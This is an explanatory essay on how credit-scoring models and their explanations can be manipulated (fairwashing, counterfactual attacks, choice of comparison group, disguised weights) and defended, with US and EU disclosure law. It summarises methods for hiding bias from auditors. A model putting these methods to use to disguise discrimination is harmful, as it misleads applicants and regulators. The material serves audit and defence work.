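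*The Unseen Hand* (2026) describes an attack that leaves the model unchanged and then reassigns some of its outputs to different people. The changes are small enough to look like natural variation, but they distort both fairness measures and SHAP values. This could work on the output of any model, including a scorecard, but anyone who has the file and the scorecard's table of points can recalculate the score and see that it does not match.

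No defence is likely to catch all fairwashing. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when a model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model. It also cites work showing that some versions of the detection problem are computationally intractable.

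### Counterfactual explanations that favour one group

Counterfactual explanations don't measure how much each feature mattered, but a lender can manipulate them too. An auditor might check whether refused women have to change as much as refused men to get a loan. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained neural networks to pass that test while secretly letting men qualify with smaller changes.

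The attack exploits the way many programs search for a counterfactual. They start from the applicant's file and make small changes that each look like an improvement, until no small change helps. The search can end at an approved file much further from the original than necessary. Slack and colleagues trained a network so that the search ended far away when it started from the real file, but nearby when it started from a copy with a small fixed change. In one illustration, the lender changes a man's age by half a year before running the search.

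On German credit data, the commonly used program DiCE found counterfactuals at an average distance of 6.3 for women and 6.8 for men, so the model looked fair. After the secret change, the average for men fell to 3.4. The network was as accurate as an ordinary one. On data about crime in communities, one search method's average distance for the favoured group fell from 35.3 to 1.8.

The researchers measured both distances from the original file, so the nearer counterfactuals already existed and the first search had missed them. A search that always finds the nearest counterfactual would defeat the attack on any model. The program by Ustun and his co-authors already does this for linear models. Slack and colleagues, who tested only neural networks, recommend fewer features, smaller models and a random starting point for the search. When they added random noise to the starting point in the crime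 data, the secret change shortened the favoured group's average distance by a factor of 1.2 instead of 20, but accuracy fell from 81% to 75%.

A lender that calculates counterfactuals exactly can still choose which true ones to disclose. In the loan example, the refused applicant could be approved with just one of these changes: utilisation 22 points lower, a debt-to-income ratio 10 points lower or an income 2,600 higher. The lender could tell favoured applicants about the easiest change and others about the hardest without saying anything false. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies this kind of selection. A lender would have less room to do this if it had to list every individual change that would lead to approval.

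### When lender and applicant have opposed interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a lender doesn't need any of these attacks. An engineer using SHAP to find a fault in a model wants the most informative explanation available. But a lender has reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to challenge, because a refused applicant may want to contest the decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) similarly argues that unless the reasons in American refusal notices have to be faithful, a creditor could give a harmless one when the real basis was a protected characteristic.

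The next step of the argument is that a complex model has no single true reason for a decision that anyone could check the stated reason against. The lender chooses the model, the explanation method, its settings and the group of people the method compares the applicant with. Experts could defend many combinations of these choices, so the lender can pick the most convenient one without breaking any rule.

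Bordt and colleagues give examples of how much these choices matter. With a typical complex model trained on the German credit data, each person had more than 100 counterfactual explanations. Fewer than half of the explanations that worked for a boosted tree also worked for logistic regression. On medical data, they compared a classifier that was right 96% of the time with the same kind of classifier trained on random labels. The SHAP values of the two were hard to tell apart.

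An outsider must run cases through the model to check whether an explanation matches it. Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone with that much access should ignore the explanations and test the decisions.

This last step is convincing for regulators but less so for applicants, who usually can't run cases through the model and may only want to know whether the lender has recorded their debts correctly. The lender's interests also aren't always opposed to those of the people receiving its explanations. A lender that deals with the same regulator every year has more to lose from a misleading explanation than one that will never hear from the applicant again. A regulator could also fix the method, settings and comparison group in advance. Even if those choices were somewhat arbitrary, the lender could no longer make them after seeing the results, although it would still choose the model.

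The argument is weaker against a linear model explained by its own weights, but some of it still applies. Suppose the lender in the loan example compares applicants with approved borrowers, whose averages are −0.1 for the debt-to-income ratio and −0.4 for card utilisation. The ratio then contributes −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.40 and utilisation −0.9 × 0.7 = −0.63, so utilisation replaces the ratio as the first reason. Bordt and colleagues expected much of their criticism not to apply to inherently interpretable models, but they knew of no research that tested such models when the parties had opposed interests. The bank example is a small test of this kind, and in it a readable formula can mislead people who look only at the sizes of its weights.

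### What outsiders can check instead

One response is to require sparse models, which use few features. If no feature is an exact combination of the others, any change to the weights would change the score of some possible applicant. A regulator could also ask how much each feature adds to accuracy. In the bank example, taxes would add nothing. Removing features also made the manipulation less effective in the counterfactual experiments. But a lender that drops one of two nearly identical features can still keep the one that sounds better in a refusal letter.

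Another reply is to give an auditor the whole model, including the code and the applicants' data. Reading the code could reveal that the model treats real and artificial inputs differently. For a linear model, the auditor needs the data as well as the weights, to confirm that taxes are always 0.4 times income. A short calculation then shows the full effect of income on the decision.

Auditors can also test outcomes. Anyone who has the decisions and the applicants' genders can see that the bank approves every man and refuses every woman, without reading an explanation. Real cases are rarely this clear, because men and women may also differ in income, and then a gap in approval rates doesn't by itself show that gender affected the decisions. A refused applicant also can't learn from an outcome test what to correct. Bordt and colleagues accept that researchers still need to work out which legal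 questions an auditor can answer just by running cases through a model.

An auditor might copy a real file, change only the gender and compare the two scores. This works for a scorecard, but a system built to recognise artificial files could give the copy a score that shows no bias. Comparing real applicants with similar finances is safer. The auditor should check the decisions in the applicants' letters as well as in the lender's database, since somebody could have reassigned the stored scores.

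## Training linear models to resist manipulation

Auditors can find a weakness only after a lender has built it into its model. The lender may be able to avoid it by choosing weights that still work after applicants change their inputs. The weights of the strategy-robust rule in Kenya were chosen this way, using measurements of how hard each kind of change was to make. Adversarial training needs only a limit on how far an attacker can move each input, and searches for the weights that perform best under the worst changes within that limit.

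### The worst-case loss

Give each past borrower a label y, which is +1 if they repaid and −1 if they defaulted. Their margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the score is on the correct side of zero. Ordinary logistic regression minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(−margin))

This loss is close to zero for a large positive margin and grows steadily as the margin becomes more negative. An attacker who can move every input by up to e can move the score by at most e‖w‖₁, so the worst attack lowers the margin by exactly that amount. Adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

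log(1 + exp(−(margin − e‖w‖₁)))

For a linear model, the formula replaces the repeated search for a damaging change to each record that training a neural network requires. The result is still an ordinary table of weights, as readable as before. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of the formula for convex losses and any norm used to measure the change, with the dual norm of w in place of the L1 norm.

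In the loan example, the sizes of the weights add up to 3.8, so an attack with e = 0.1 lowers every margin by 0.38. The table shows how this changes the loss for three borrowers, assuming a score of zero means even odds of repayment.

| Borrower | Margin | Loss | Margin under attack | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly on the correct side | 5.00 | 0.007 | 4.62 | 0.010 |
| The refused applicant, if they would have defaulted | 0.65 | 0.420 | 0.27 | 0.567 |
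| Clearly on the wrong side | −2.00 | 2.127 | −2.38 | 2.469 |

An ordinary L1 penalty adds the same multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the average loss whatever the margins are. In adversarial training, the attack adds almost nothing to the first borrower's loss and 0.34 to the third's. Goodfellow and colleagues, who derived the logistic version, point out that this extra loss can fade once a model makes confident, correct predictions. They consider an L1 penalty more pessimistic because it never fades. When they trained neural networks on handwritten digits, training against attacks of 0.25 per pixel worked well, but an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer left a network with more than 5% error on its own training data.

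In lending, the extra loss would probably not fade much. For each borrower, it grows with ‖w‖₁ at a rate of e times the probability that the model, under attack, gives to the wrong outcome. If 7% of borrowers default and the features barely separate them from those who repay, that probability averages about 0.13 even before the attack (2 × 0.93 × 0.07). Training with e = 0.1 then at first acts much like an L1 penalty with coefficient 0.013. Goodfellow and his co-authors warn that when a model already fits its data poorly, adversarial training makes the fit worse.

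Galloway and colleagues prefer ordinary penalties for another reason. Adversarial training shifts every record's margin by the same amount, while a penalty changes the scale of the scores. They found that penalties worked over a wider range of settings, and that training against one kind of attack tended to make models more vulnerable to others.

### Halving one weight

Suppose the lender halves the weight on card utilisation, from −0.9 to −0.45, to make the model harder to manipulate. The absolute values of the weights then add up to 3.35, so the same attack lowers margins by 0.335 instead of 0.38. But the lender also loses some genuine evidence about who will default. The refused applicant's score rises from −0.65 to −0.515, and if they would have defaulted, their margin under attack falls from 0.27 to 0.18. Halving the weight raises the margin under attack only for borrowers whose utilisation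 pointed to the wrong outcome, or to the right one by less than 0.1 standard deviations.

It also changes which attack is easiest. The table shows how far the refused applicant has to move, in standard deviations.

| What the applicant changes | Weight of −0.9 | Weight of −0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| All five features equally | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Income, debt-to-income ratio and utilisation equally | 0.30 | 0.29 |
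| Utilisation only | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| Debt-to-income ratio only | 0.81 | 0.64 |

To get the loan by changing only utilisation, the applicant must now lower it by 34 percentage points instead of 22. But they can also get the loan by lowering their debt-to-income ratio by about 8 points, which is a smaller change in standard deviations than the 22-point drop in utilisation that used to be enough.

This applicant is not unusual. If the features are independent and the cut-off is the average score, the formula from Vilucchio and colleagues implies that an attack with e = 0.1 could reverse 16.6% of decisions with the old weight and 16.2% with the new one. It could still reverse 8% of decisions if the model used only late payments. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor would not change these figures. A linear model with five features can't become much more robust, however the lender trains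 it.

### When a penalty is already a defence

Many lenders already penalise large weights to avoid overfitting, and this gives them some protection against manipulation. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, show exactly how much for one kind of linear classifier. A support vector machine uses the loss max(0, 1 − margin), which is zero once the margin reaches 1. Suppose an attacker can change the training records by a total of c, divided among them in any way. If no linear boundary separates the two classes perfectly, the worst possible total loss is

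ordinary total loss + c‖w‖

where the norm of w is dual to the one that measures the changes. At least one record is on the wrong side of the boundary, and its loss rises by one for every unit its margin falls. The attacker can do no better than to spend the whole budget on that record. Minimising the worst-case loss is therefore the same as training an ordinary support vector machine with a penalty of c‖w‖.

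A shared budget describes lending poorly, because each applicant can change their own file. If every record had its own budget of c, the equivalent penalty could be as large as c‖w‖ times the number of records, or 150,000c‖w‖ for a dataset of 150,000 borrowers. Xu and colleagues consider this overly cautious, because random errors in different records would not all do the worst possible damage at once. Applicants who follow the same published advice could come much closer to that worst case, so a penalty the lender chose for accuracy on past data may give too little protection.

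*Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) shows a similar result for regression. It assumes that the errors in each feature i, taken across all records, have a straight-line length of at most cᵢ. The worst-case error then equals the ordinary error, also measured as a straight-line length, plus c₁|w₁| + … + cₙ|wₙ|. When the features are on a common scale and the limits are equal, minimizing this worst-case error gives the same solutions as LASSO.

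Such exact matches are not the rule. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization in linear and matrix regression*, work out when they hold and show that in general they do not. If each record in a regression has its own limit e, for example, the worst-case loss is the average of

(|y − w·x| + e‖w‖)²

where y is now the numerical outcome and the norm is again the dual one. The penalty is inside the square, so it costs more for records that the model already predicts badly. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, place this method at one end of a family and a variant of LASSO at the other. The variant limits the root-mean-square change across all records, so an attacker can concentrate on a few. In their simulations on unaltered data,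 the error of every version they tried shrank at the same rate as the sample grew, so the choice within the family should depend on the attack a lender expects.

### Results from adversarially trained regression

Ribeiro and his co-authors compared the methods on data from 442 diabetes patients, with ten variables for each patient. As they raised e, the weights followed almost the same paths as when the LASSO penalty increases, and some reached exactly zero.

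Above a certain value of e, every weight is zero and the model predicts the same outcome for everyone. If the features and the outcome are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that value is about 1.25 times the strongest correlation between any feature and the outcome. For example, if the best feature has a correlation of 0.3, every weight is zero once e reaches 0.38, meaning an attacker can move each feature by 0.38 standard deviations. The method can therefore protect weak predictors against large changes only by discarding them.

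The researchers also found that e can be chosen without knowing how noisy the outcomes are, whereas LASSO requires this knowledge. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) recommends the value that would set every weight to zero 95% of the time if the outcomes were pure noise. This default is meant to give accurate predictions, and it shrinks as the data grow. For ten independent features, it would be about 0.11 standard deviations with 1,000 borrowers but only 0.009 with 150,000, which is too small to be a real defence. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025), which extends the method to nonlinear models, also distinguishes improving predictions from defending against changes of a fixed size. To resist manipulation, a large lender would have to base e on what applicants can actually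 change.

In the 2024 paper, adversarially trained models using the default value did better than LASSO on all seven regression datasets, none of which concerned credit, when an attacker could move each input by 0.2. The paper measured performance by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains, which is negative if the model does worse than always predicting the average. On abalone data, LASSO scored −0.37 and the adversarially trained model 0.18. The gap was much smaller for house sales, where LASSO scored 0.39 and the adversarially trained model 0.43. On unaltered data about 504 lines of wheat, LASSO scored 0.38 and the adversarially trained model 0.35, a difference well within the uncertainty.

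### Applicants who all push the same way

Standard adversarial training lowers every margin, so it prepares the model for attackers who make bad borrowers look good and good borrowers look bad. This is a flaw in lending because no applicant wants to look like a worse risk.

If all applicants game the model equally, the lender can keep its old weights and raise the cut-off, by 0.38 in the loan example. Changing the weights helps only if some applicants game more than others, and it helps especially if the riskiest applicants game the most. A lender could train for that case by lowering only the defaulters' margins. The rule tested in Kenya suits lending better, if the lender can measure how easily people can change each feature.

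### What happens to the weights and the reasons

The kind of attack a lender trains its model to resist affects how many features the model's explanations include. To resist small changes to every input, training limits the sum of the weights' absolute values, which tends to keep a few features and set the other weights to zero. If the lender is instead concerned about a large change to one input, training limits the largest weight, which tends to produce a model that uses many features with similar weights.

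*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) gives a small example of the first effect. It considers two training records of the same class, with values (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and an attacker who can move each input by 0.25. In a model without a constant, ordinary training would favour giving the first input twice the weight of the second. But the attacker can cancel the second input completely in the first record, so adversarial training eventually puts all the weight on the first input. This happens extremely slowly. The paper's formula suggests that after a million training steps the second weight would still be about a fifth of the first. If a lender stopped training early, its explanations would include a feature that the best robust model does not use. Ribeiro and his co-authors' specialised solvers are meant to avoid such slow convergence.

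*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) finds the same preference for few inputs in linear classifiers and extends the finding to neural networks. Vävinggren and others in Ribeiro's group use this preference to summarise genetic data with fewer variables. In *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (Vävinggren, Bach and colleagues, 2026), they do this by training against hypothetical attacks, and they stress that resisting bad data is not the aim.

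The type of penalty also affects how well a model resists manipulation. Galloway and his co-authors trained two logistic regressions to distinguish images of the digits 3 and 7, and each misclassified about 4% of unaltered images. When an attacker could change every pixel by 0.25, the model with an L1 penalty misclassified 43% of images and the model with an L2 penalty misclassified 64%.

A model with fewer features gives a refused applicant a shorter explanation that is easier to check. Spreading the weight across related features can hide what mattered. Suppose the lender replaces utilisation with three nearly identical versions of it, each with a weight of −0.3. If the refused applicant has a value of 0.3 on all three, each contributes −0.09. Low income, at −0.10, then becomes the second reason for the refusal, although utilisation as a whole still contributes −0.27. To avoid this, the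 lender would have to add up the contributions of related features before ranking the reasons.

Even halving the weight on utilisation can change the reasons a lender gives. If the lender compares applicants with the average applicant, the order of the reasons stays the same, with contributions of −0.32 from the debt-to-income ratio, −0.135 from utilisation and −0.10 from income. But if it compares them with approved borrowers, as in the earlier example, utilisation's contribution shrinks from −0.63 to −0.315, and the debt-to-income ratio, at −0.40, becomes the first reason.

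An L1 penalty, which limits the total size of the weights, also rules out the crudest disguises. The imaginary bank hid its bias against women by using weights of 400.1 on income and −1000 on taxes. The penalty would favour the original weights of 0.1 and 0, which have the smallest total size of all the weights that give the same scores. But it would not remove the weight on gender, and it would still leave the lender some choice when two inputs are exactly equal, as income and taxes are in the loan example. Weights of 0.5 on income and 0 on taxes have the same total size as 0 and 0.5, so the lender could still decide whether to blame low income or low tax payments.

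Xu and colleagues prove that when a training method favours few features, removing one training record can change the model a lot. Training a model to resist applicants' changes may therefore make the reasons for its decisions more likely to change when it is retrained.

### Limits on points, fixed directions and verified inputs

A lender can also restrict the scorecard directly, for example by capping the number of points a feature can add. The refused applicant is 19 points short, so if no changeable feature could add more than 18, they would have to change at least two to be approved.

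A cap on weights works in a similar way but makes it easier to manipulate the decision by changing several features at once. If the lender caps the weights on the debt-to-income ratio and utilisation at 0.6 in absolute value, the applicant's score becomes −0.48. The smallest change to one of these two features that would reverse the decision rises from 0.72 to 0.80 standard deviations. But if the applicant changes both features and income by equal amounts, the change required in each falls from 0.30 to 0.28 standard deviations. Capping the weights on all features would most reduce the weight on late payments, which are hard for applicants to manipulate and are the feature most informative about risk.

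Another option is to fix the direction of each effect, so that more debt can never raise a score. This would rule out the lopsided weights of −1.5 and +0.6 on two versions of utilisation. It would also rule out advice like that in an example from Ustun and colleagues, where a late payment helped an applicant get approved. Applicants would then receive reasons that make sense to them. But a fixed direction doesn't prevent obvious attacks such as overstating income, and it reduces accuracy wherever the real relationship changes direction.

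The third option is to rely more on inputs that applicants can't easily change. *Robust Regression and Lasso* sets separate limits on how much each feature can change, and this approach also works for logistic regression. If the lender gives each feature j its own limit eⱼ, the worst attack moves the score by e₁|w₁| + … + eₙ|wₙ|. Suppose applicants can shift income and the debt-to-income ratio by 0.2 and utilisation by 0.3, but can't alter the other two features. They can then raise their scores by 0.10 + 0.16 + 0.27 = 0.53. Training with these limits would penalise the weight on utilisation most heavily and wouldn't penalise the weights on credit history and late payments.

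Checking inputs can reduce manipulation more than changing weights. If the lender verified income and debts well enough to prevent any misreporting, the possible gain would fall from 0.53 to 0.27. Halving the weight on utilisation would reduce it only to about 0.40, and would also discard useful information.

Giving more weight to verified history may disadvantage people with short credit records. For example, a young applicant might have an income 0.5 standard deviations above average, a debt-to-income ratio and utilisation both 0.3 below, an average late-payment record, and a credit history 1.5 standard deviations shorter than average. They score 0.25 + 0.24 + 0.27 − 0.60 = 0.16 and get the loan. If the lender halves the weight on utilisation and raises the weight on length of history from 0.4 to 0.5, they score −0.125 and are refused. The main reason is their short credit history, which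 they can lengthen only by waiting.

None of the studies described here measures how much caps or fixed directions harm such applicants. The closest evidence comes from Avery and his co-authors, who rebuilt a score without authorised-user accounts. The new score was almost as accurate overall, but authorised users with few accounts of their own scored lower on average, and a lender that checked only overall accuracy would have missed almost all of that harm.

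## What reasons for a credit decision are for, and which survive tampering

The young applicant refused for a short credit history might want the lender's reasons simply to understand the refusal, to find mistakes in their file, to learn what to do before applying again, or to get evidence if they suspect discrimination. The lender's staff and bank supervisors also use explanations to check whether the model makes sense. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, Congress in 1976 wanted lenders to have to give reasons because this would deter discrimination and teach applicants where their credit fell short.

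Tampering can ruin an explanation for one purpose and leave it sound for another.

| Purpose | False inputs | Poisoned training data | Altered weights or explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the applicant why | True of the model, but wrong about the person | True of the model | Defeated |
| Correcting errors and qualifying later | Intact if the applicant sees the recorded figures | Errors still visible, but the advice may be bad | Ranking of reasons unreliable, but advice about real changes can still hold |
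| Revealing discrimination | Shows bias in the model, but not in how staff enter data | Shows which features count, but not that false records changed their weights | Defeated, unless someone also tests the decisions |
| Checking the model | Does not reveal false inputs | Reveals a reversed weight, but probably not a shrunken one | Defeated if the checker has only the weights, but not if they also have the data |

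### True of the model, wrong about the person

Suppose somebody earns 6,200 a month and pays 1,500 towards debts, but a clerk records the income as 5,000. The rest of the file is the same as in the loan example. The correct income would give a score of about 0.04 and the lender would approve the loan, but the recorded income gives −0.65, so the lender refuses. The first reason is that debts are too high relative to income, the second is card utilisation, and the third, far behind, is low income.

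These reasons are faithful, because the model did use a debt-to-income ratio of 30%. But the person's real ratio is 24%, slightly better than average. Somebody who gets only the list of reasons may start paying off debts when they only need to send in a payslip. To find the mistake, they have to see the income or ratio the lender recorded.

Reasons for refusals also reveal only the mistakes that hurt applicants. The European bank's loan officers understated debts to get loans approved, and Colombian officials made families look poorer so they would qualify for benefits. These applicants were not refused, so a rule requiring reasons for refusals would not have exposed the false figures.

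If false training records have changed the weights, an applicant can still learn why the model refused them and check their own file. Advice on how to qualify is less useful. It works as long as the lender keeps the poisoned model, but following it may not make the applicant more likely to repay. For example, if the false records reversed the weight on card utilisation, accurate advice would be to run up a higher balance.

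Shifting weight between linked inputs distorts the reasons given for a decision more than it distorts advice about real changes. If taxes always rise and fall with income, the lender can choose which of the two to blame. But in the loan example, a raise of 2,600 a month adds 0.65 to the score if the debt-to-income ratio stays the same, however the lender divides the weight between income and taxes. The ranking of reasons changes with the weights, but the statement "we would have approved you with a monthly income 2,600 higher" is true under all of them. The lender can still choose which true statement to give.

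Explanations of a model also miss discrimination that happens before the model runs. If loan officers corrected figures more readily for men than for women, the weights would not show it. And if a lender hides a bias by altering the weights, as the imaginary bank did, an investigator has to compare the lender's decisions or examine the weights together with applicants' data.

### What American lenders have to disclose

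Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. Anyone the lender refuses is entitled to a statement of reasons, according to the official text from GovInfo. The lender can send the reasons automatically or tell the applicant how to request them. The statement must contain the specific reasons for the refusal (GPO, 2011). Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, it is "insufficient" to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards, according to a passage quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

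The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on these rules, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. If a loan officer refuses an applicant who passed the scorecard, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment. A lender that relied on a credit bureau's score may also have to list the main factors behind that score, but it must still give its own reasons.

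This rule concerns faithfulness to the model, so a reason based on a false income can satisfy it. The commentary also lets lenders disclose very little. They need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". According to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A list of up to four factor names gives little help to someone trying to game the model, but also little to an applicant whose income was recorded wrongly.

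Under the commentary, the lender can choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with either the average for all applicants or the average for those who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they give similar results. But the two approved methods can give different reasons. Suppose the lender in the loan example becomes stricter and approves only scores of 1 or more. If the features are independent and follow bell curves, the average for applicants who only just pass is better than the overall average on every feature. The table shows how far the refused applicant falls short under each method, in units of score.

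| Feature | Shortfall from all applicants | Shortfall from those who only just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Card utilisation | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Income | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Recent late payments | 0 | 0.44 |
| Length of credit history | None | 0.01 |

Late payments are not a reason under the first method, because the applicant's record is average, but they rank third under the second, far ahead of income. The lender can therefore comply with the commentary and still influence which reasons the applicant reads by choosing the method, without changing the weights.

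#### The withdrawn guidance on algorithms

The bureau had issued two circulars on refusals by algorithms. Circular 2022-03 was about lenders that use complex models. Zhong and colleagues quote Rohit Chopra, then the bureau's director, as saying that an applicant's right to a specific explanation is just as strong when the company doesn't understand its own algorithm. The other, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), was about lenders that use the bureau's sample refusal forms, which contain a checklist of common reasons.

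Neither circular appears to be in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said it would reduce its enforcement. In January 2026, it cited the same policy against unnecessary guidance when it withdrew a joint statement about Regulation B (Federal Register, 2026).

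Reasons still have to be specific and accurate whatever kind of model the lender uses, because the withdrawal did not change the Act, the regulation or the commentary. Lenders and applicants have lost the bureau's own account of how those requirements apply to complex models. The consumer law centre NCLC (2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. Little has changed for a lender with a scorecard, since it can read its reasons directly from the table of points.

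#### Less room to challenge outcomes

A 2026 change to Regulation B matters more for discrimination. The regulation used to recognise the "effects test", under which a practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender did not intend the harm. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* records that a final rule of 22 April 2026 removed the test and stated that the Act does not recognise such liability. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The National Urban League and an association of community development organisations challenged it in a federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

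Comparing outcomes across groups is one of the few checks that still work when a lender has disguised its model's weights. Under the new rule, a gap in outcomes can help show that a lender treated people differently on purpose, but it is not enough by itself. The lender's explanation of its model therefore becomes more important as evidence, even though the lender controls that explanation.

The imaginary bank used gender directly, so it would break the law with or without the effects test. Models that use a stand-in for a protected characteristic are harder to deal with. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as such stand-ins, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). If a model relied on rental history, a faithful reason code would name it, but the applicant could not tell whether it had stood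 in for a protected characteristic.

#### Colorado's approach

Colorado will soon require more of banks than federal law does. Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks there will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes. The state has also adopted rules that cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

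The person with the wrongly recorded income would see the 5,000 and could correct it. Showing applicants their own data also does little to help them game the model, because it reveals which features the lender uses but not how much each one counts.

### What European lenders have to disclose

European data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, which Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) recount in *Explaining Explainability*. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract because of a poor score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit information firm. She later obtained a score showing very good credit, but the firm cited trade secrets and would not properly explain the first one.

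The Court ruled that the firm had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had applied to her personal data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough. Trade secrecy is not an absolute defence, and in a dispute the firm may have to show the protected information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Bauer and colleagues read the judgment as calling for an explanation of what would have had to be different for this woman to get another score.

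That is a counterfactual explanation. For a linear model, it survives some tampering that American reason codes do not, such as moving weight from income to taxes or choosing another comparison group. But it is also more useful for gaming than a list of factor names.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive goes further for loans. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, give their own view, and request a review. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026.

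The AI Act treats most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. If a decision based on such a system significantly harms someone, Article 86 gives them the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides that right. If ordinary logistic regression turns out not to count as AI under the Act, a refused applicant would have to rely on data protection and consumer credit law.

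Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change how they work or what they produce. Where appropriate, their defences must cover poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as credit scoring, to December 2027 at the latest.

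### Disclosure against resistance

European lenders that use AI must therefore explain their models under one set of rules and make them hard to manipulate under another. Bauer and colleagues point out that whatever a scoring firm tells one customer is unlikely to stay confidential for long, and that this may affect which models firms build.

The rules conflict less than this suggests, because they mostly deal with different people. Article 15 is aimed at outsiders who attack a system. It fits forged payslips and false training records well, but it fits poorly when an applicant pays down a card balance just before the statement date, since that person has neither broken into anything nor submitted a false figure. It also doesn't stop a lender from disguising its own model's weights. Only the duties to explain decisions, and the powers of courts and regulators to check those explanations,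 address that.

The conflict is over advice on how to qualify, since the same advice can help an applicant improve their finances or game the model. American law largely avoids this problem by letting lenders name a factor without telling applicants how to qualify. The European ruling favours the applicant, so a European lender has more reason to verify its inputs and prefer features that are hard to fake.

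To have its model checked, a lender can disclose everything to a few people instead of a little to everybody. Bauer and colleagues propose that a trusted intermediary between consumers and scoring companies produce reports explaining how the scores work. If the intermediary received the applicants' data as well as the weights, it could detect the trick with income and taxes without publishing the data or the weights. It would have to be independent of the scoring companies, because they have an interest in what the reports contain.

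### Rudin's case for readable models

All these duties are easier to meet if the model is readable. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 paper that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black-box models and use inherently interpretable ones instead. A post-hoc explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and a refused applicant can't tell whether theirs is one of the wrong cases.

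Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. Usually many models fit the same data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. This applies mainly to tables of meaningful features, such as loan files, and much less to images. Zhong and colleagues, including Rudin, add that modern algorithms can find short sets of rules that are about as accurate as black boxes. The Twente study of Lending Club loans fits this view, since logistic regression ranked borrowers almost as well as two neural networks.

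A readable model also makes data errors easier to find. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, which can use more than 130 pieces of information about a person. A typing mistake in one of them can change the result without anyone noticing. On a scorecard with five features, the defendant or credit applicant could check every entry.

The usual reply is that making a model readable can make it less accurate. FinRegLab's *AI FAQS* explains that developers can make a machine learning model about as transparent as ordinary logistic regression by, for example, limiting the number of features or allowing only linear relationships, but that the model may then perform worse. Accuracy matters to applicants as well as lenders, because a more accurate model approves fewer people who can't repay and refuses fewer who would have repaid, and a clear explanation does little to make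 up for a mistaken refusal.

Neither side can settle this in general, but a lender can settle it for its own loans by training both kinds of model and comparing their accuracy. If they are equally accurate, the black box is hard to justify. If the black box is more accurate, the lender should also check which applicants it predicts better, since the gain may be mainly for people with short credit records, whom a few conventional features describe poorly.

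Another objection is that a simple formula can be hard to understand if its inputs are complicated. FinRegLab describes a model whose three most important features are each an algorithm-generated combination of the applicant's total debt, number of credit cards and credit score. Even if the final step were an ordinary sum, nobody could easily say how more debt would affect the result. The weights on income and taxes raise a similar problem, even though those inputs are simple. Rudin's argument therefore supports short models with meaningful, distinct features more than it supports linear models as such.

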